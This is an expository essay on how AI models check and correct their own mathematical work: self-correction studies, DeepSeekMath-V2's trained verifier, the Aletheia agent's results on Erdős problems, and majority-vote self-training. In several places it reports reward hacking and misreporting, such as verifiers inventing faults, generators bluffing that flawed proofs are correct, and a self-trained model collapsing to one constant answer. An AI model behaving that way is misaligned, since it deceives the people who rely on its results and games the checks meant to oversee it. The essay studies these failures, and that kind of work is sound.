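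### Self-correction without feedback

Early attempts to have models correct themselves went badly. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review their answer and answer again, with no outside information. On school mathematics problems, two rounds of self-correction lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 from 75.9% to 74.7%, of GPT-4 from 95.5% to 89.0%, and of Llama-2 from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

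Earlier experiments had reported improvements, but Huang and colleagues traced some of these to an answer key. When the program stopped revising as soon as the answer was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%. This procedure cannot lower accuracy, because the model never revises a right answer, but it only works on problems whose answers are already known.

In April 2025, many Lean users doubted that models could manage without a kernel to check their proofs. The best public models had just averaged less than 2 points out of 42 on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. In *Proof or Bluff*, an online discussion of that result, van Doorn and Buzzard (2025) argued that complicated mathematical reasoning needs a trusted verifier such as Lean, though van Doorn said new techniques might change this. By July, Gemini Deep Think had reached its gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad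 without Lean.

The change comes partly from stronger models and partly from repeated checking and revision, as in the olympiad system that Ju and colleagues cite. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that a model can recognize flaws it missed while writing a proof if it later reads the finished proof without the working that led to it. They suggest this may be because training encourages models to bluff, or because a long train of thought makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

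### Training a judge: DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, went further and trained a model to judge proofs written in ordinary language. The usual reward for a correct final answer does not work for problems that ask for a proof. The new training had four parts:

1. Experts graded examples. A language model attempted problems from a collection of 17,503, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0.
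2. A verifier learned to predict the grades. It reads a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score s′. If the expert's score was s, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.
3. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to check the verifier's complaints. Without it, the verifier could earn full reward by correctly scoring a bad proof 0 because of a fault that it had made up. Experts therefore graded the verifier's reports as well, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. Its score then multiplied the verifier's reward.
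4. A generator learned to write proofs and assess them, with the trained verifier supplying the scores.

Adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. But the meta-verifier itself measured that quality, so the figure is not independent evidence.

Before the fourth part, a generator that had to write a proof and assess it in the same reply tended to declare it correct, even when the verifier easily found faults. Shao and colleagues changed this with the reward

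R = 0.76 · (score of the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-assessment),

where accuracy covers both the predicted score and whether the faults it names are real. For extreme cases, this gives:

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Says it is correct, with sound reasons | 1.00 |
| Correct | Says it is fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Identifies the real flaw | 0.24 |
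| Fatally flawed | Says it is correct | 0 |

Admitting a failure therefore earns more than bluffing, and finding the flaw and repairing it before answering earns most of all.

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler, so the verifier needs harder examples. To produce them, the program runs the verifier many times on each new proof, and the meta-verifier votes on whether each complaint is real. If it confirms enough of the complaints from the runs that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no complaints, the proof gets a 1. The program discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' labels, but give no figure.

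Repeated checking can catch mistakes that the verifier usually misses. If the verifier detects a certain mistake in only 10% of its readings, the chance that 64 independent readings all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the verifier never detects the mistake, the program labels the proof correct, and the verifier trains on that label.

For the hardest contest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs:

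| Contest | Fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam Competition 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% (118 of 120) |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the best human score in that Putnam Competition was 90. The proof of every fully solved problem had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the generator usually found real faults in its own proofs.

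This is strong evidence that a system can iterate successfully on contest mathematics without a kernel. The scores do not show how much the meta-verifier or the reward for honest assessment contributed, because the system also used a lot of computation on each problem. Starting the loop also required experts who could reliably tell good proofs from bad ones.

### A research agent that checks its own work

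Feng and colleagues tried a similar arrangement on research problems with Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent built on Gemini Deep Think. One part of the agent writes a solution in ordinary language, a verifier looks for errors, and a third part revises the solution, until the verifier accepts it or the agent reaches its limit. Aletheia can also search the web for published results.

In December 2025, they ran Aletheia on 700 problems by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 answers, and mathematicians were able to classify 200 of them:

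| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only under a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

In five of the last 13 cases, Aletheia found an existing solution in the literature, and in four it rediscovered a published result. The remaining four answers appeared to be new, although two solved only part of a problem.

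A version of Aletheia with a newer base model returned answers to 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems, which earned 96% of the available points. The newer model explains some of the contrast with the Erdős problems, but one would expect a large difference even with the same judge, because right answers to open problems are much rarer.

Retrying until the verifier approves raises the chance that a bad proof is accepted. If a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of bad proofs, a generator that submits ten different bad proofs has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. Aletheia returned an answer to 199 (about 29%) of the 687 problems for which it had no confirmed solution. Feng and colleagues observe that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer. A verifier that uses the same interpretation will not flag the problem.

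Aletheia did much better on FirstProof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' own research whose solutions were unpublished until after the deadline. Feng and colleagues ran it twice with newer models. Both runs answered the same six problems and gave no solution to the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged four of the six answers correct in one run and five in the other. The published result of six correct answers counts the better of the two answers to each problem, and people had to identify which was better. Declining to answer is still valuable because it saves experts from reading hopeless proofs.

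To test the value of the loop, Feng and colleagues ran Deep Think alone, with the same base model, on the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computation as Aletheia. This comparison probably overstates Aletheia's advantage, because it includes only problems that Aletheia had solved.

These figures describe models from around the beginning of 2026, and general-purpose models have since solved far harder problems. The figures are still useful because Feng and colleagues reported the outcome of all 700 attempts, which is rare in announcements of solved problems.

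### Training on agreement

Another way to do without a checker is to ask a model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Each attempt then receives a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 otherwise. This needs no judge or answer key, but it works only where a program can easily compare answers, so it suits numerical answers better than proofs.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, usually taking a majority vote over 32 attempts at each problem. It worked surprisingly well for a while. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new problems as before training. On two of the three training sets, it matched a copy trained on the true answers.

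On the third and hardest set, performance peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Because the reward measures agreement among the model's own answers, always giving the same answer earns the maximum reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that earned full reward for answering 0 to two science questions during training. It had correctly worked out that the first question's solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and it had derived the right formula for the second, which asked for the maximum speed of a wheel.

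Agreement can also mislead on a single problem. Suppose a model answers 12 in 40% of its attempts and the correct answer, 15, in 35%. A majority vote would reward 12. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training on such a reward drives the probability of the most common answer towards 1, so the model's accuracy would fall from 35% towards zero.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a good explanation of why the method works despite wrong majority votes. Each training step adds up the parameter changes suggested by many problems. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The changes from wrong majority votes pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while those from right votes pointed in a common direction.

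Another experiment deliberately reversed correct labels. Reversing 20% of them at random left the average direction of training unchanged. Reversing the same share by a rule based on response length pulled training far off course, and at about 30% it pointed slightly away from the right direction. Whether errors follow a common pattern therefore matters more than how many there are.

Training with true answers still worked better than training with voting. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of the model's majority answer on a standard test rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true answers. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, and only for a short time, so they did not study the later collapse. They expect voting to fail when many problems lead the model to the same mistake, such as a widespread misconception.

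Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse by stopping training when accuracy fell on a small set of problems with known answers, by using only the easiest third of the problems, or by taking the votes from the original model so that the model in training could not influence them. The first method restores a little outside checking. The other two limit how far the model can move beyond what it already does well.

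An alternative to having one model vote with itself is to ask several different models. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, gives promising arguments to two or three other models and asks them to find mistakes. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026), he says that their objections often save him time, but that he does not treat their agreement as confirmation because their errors are not independent. With a rule that three judges like the one in the first example must all approve an answer, only about 1% of the accepted answers would be wrong if the judges made independent mistakes, but half would still be wrong if they all made the same mistakes.

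### Extending the reach of checking

Developers could bring more subjects within the reach of exact checkers, train better judges, or use exact checkers to test and correct the judges.

Formalizing more of a subject gives the most reliable training signal, and it is quickly becoming easier. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using language models in economic theory, mentions a project that translated large parts of a topology textbook into about 130,000 lines of formal mathematics in roughly two weeks. But many questions have no formal version that captures what people want to know. A kernel can check that an auction has a certain property if bidders behave as the theorem assumes, but not whether real bidders do. In much of law, medicine and policy, the difficult question is whether such assumptions hold in practice.

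A judge can be trained wherever experts can grade examples, and DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a judge can become good enough to guide a very strong prover. The method does not need definitions or a library. Its main weakness is that the loop has no way to catch mistakes that both the judge and the generator miss, and a generator trained against the judge is likely to produce such mistakes. Mathematics may be an unusually favorable case, because experts mostly agree on whether a step follows. Even there, two of the seven experts who examined one of Aletheia's FirstProof answers did not rate it correct. In fields where experts disagree more often, or learn the truth only years later, a judge may learn to reward whatever graders find persuasive.

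Developers can anchor a judge to formal checks by comparing its verdicts with a kernel's on proofs that exist in both ordinary language and Lean. This would measure how often the judge accepts bad proofs, and the disagreements could serve as training examples. The comparison is useful mainly because a kernel does not miss the same errors as a language model. Developers already combine the two kinds of checking on individual results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Harmonic's prover Aristotle formalized GPT-5.2 Pro's proofs of several Erdős problems.

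Certifying results this way does not yet show that a judge trained on a kernel's verdicts would be reliable elsewhere. A failed translation into Lean does not prove that the original argument was wrong, so the training examples would need care. More importantly, the judge would learn from subjects that people can formalize, and its error rate there might be a poor guide to its error rate on a legal argument. In the *Proof or Bluff* discussion, Joseph Myers pointed out that a good reputation for one version of an AI system wouldn't necessarily carry over to the next. The same applies to a new subject, so people would have to measure the judge's errors again on problems from that subject whose answers they can establish another way. Within mathematics, anchoring looks like the best of these approaches, because a kernel can keep correcting the judge as the generator improves.
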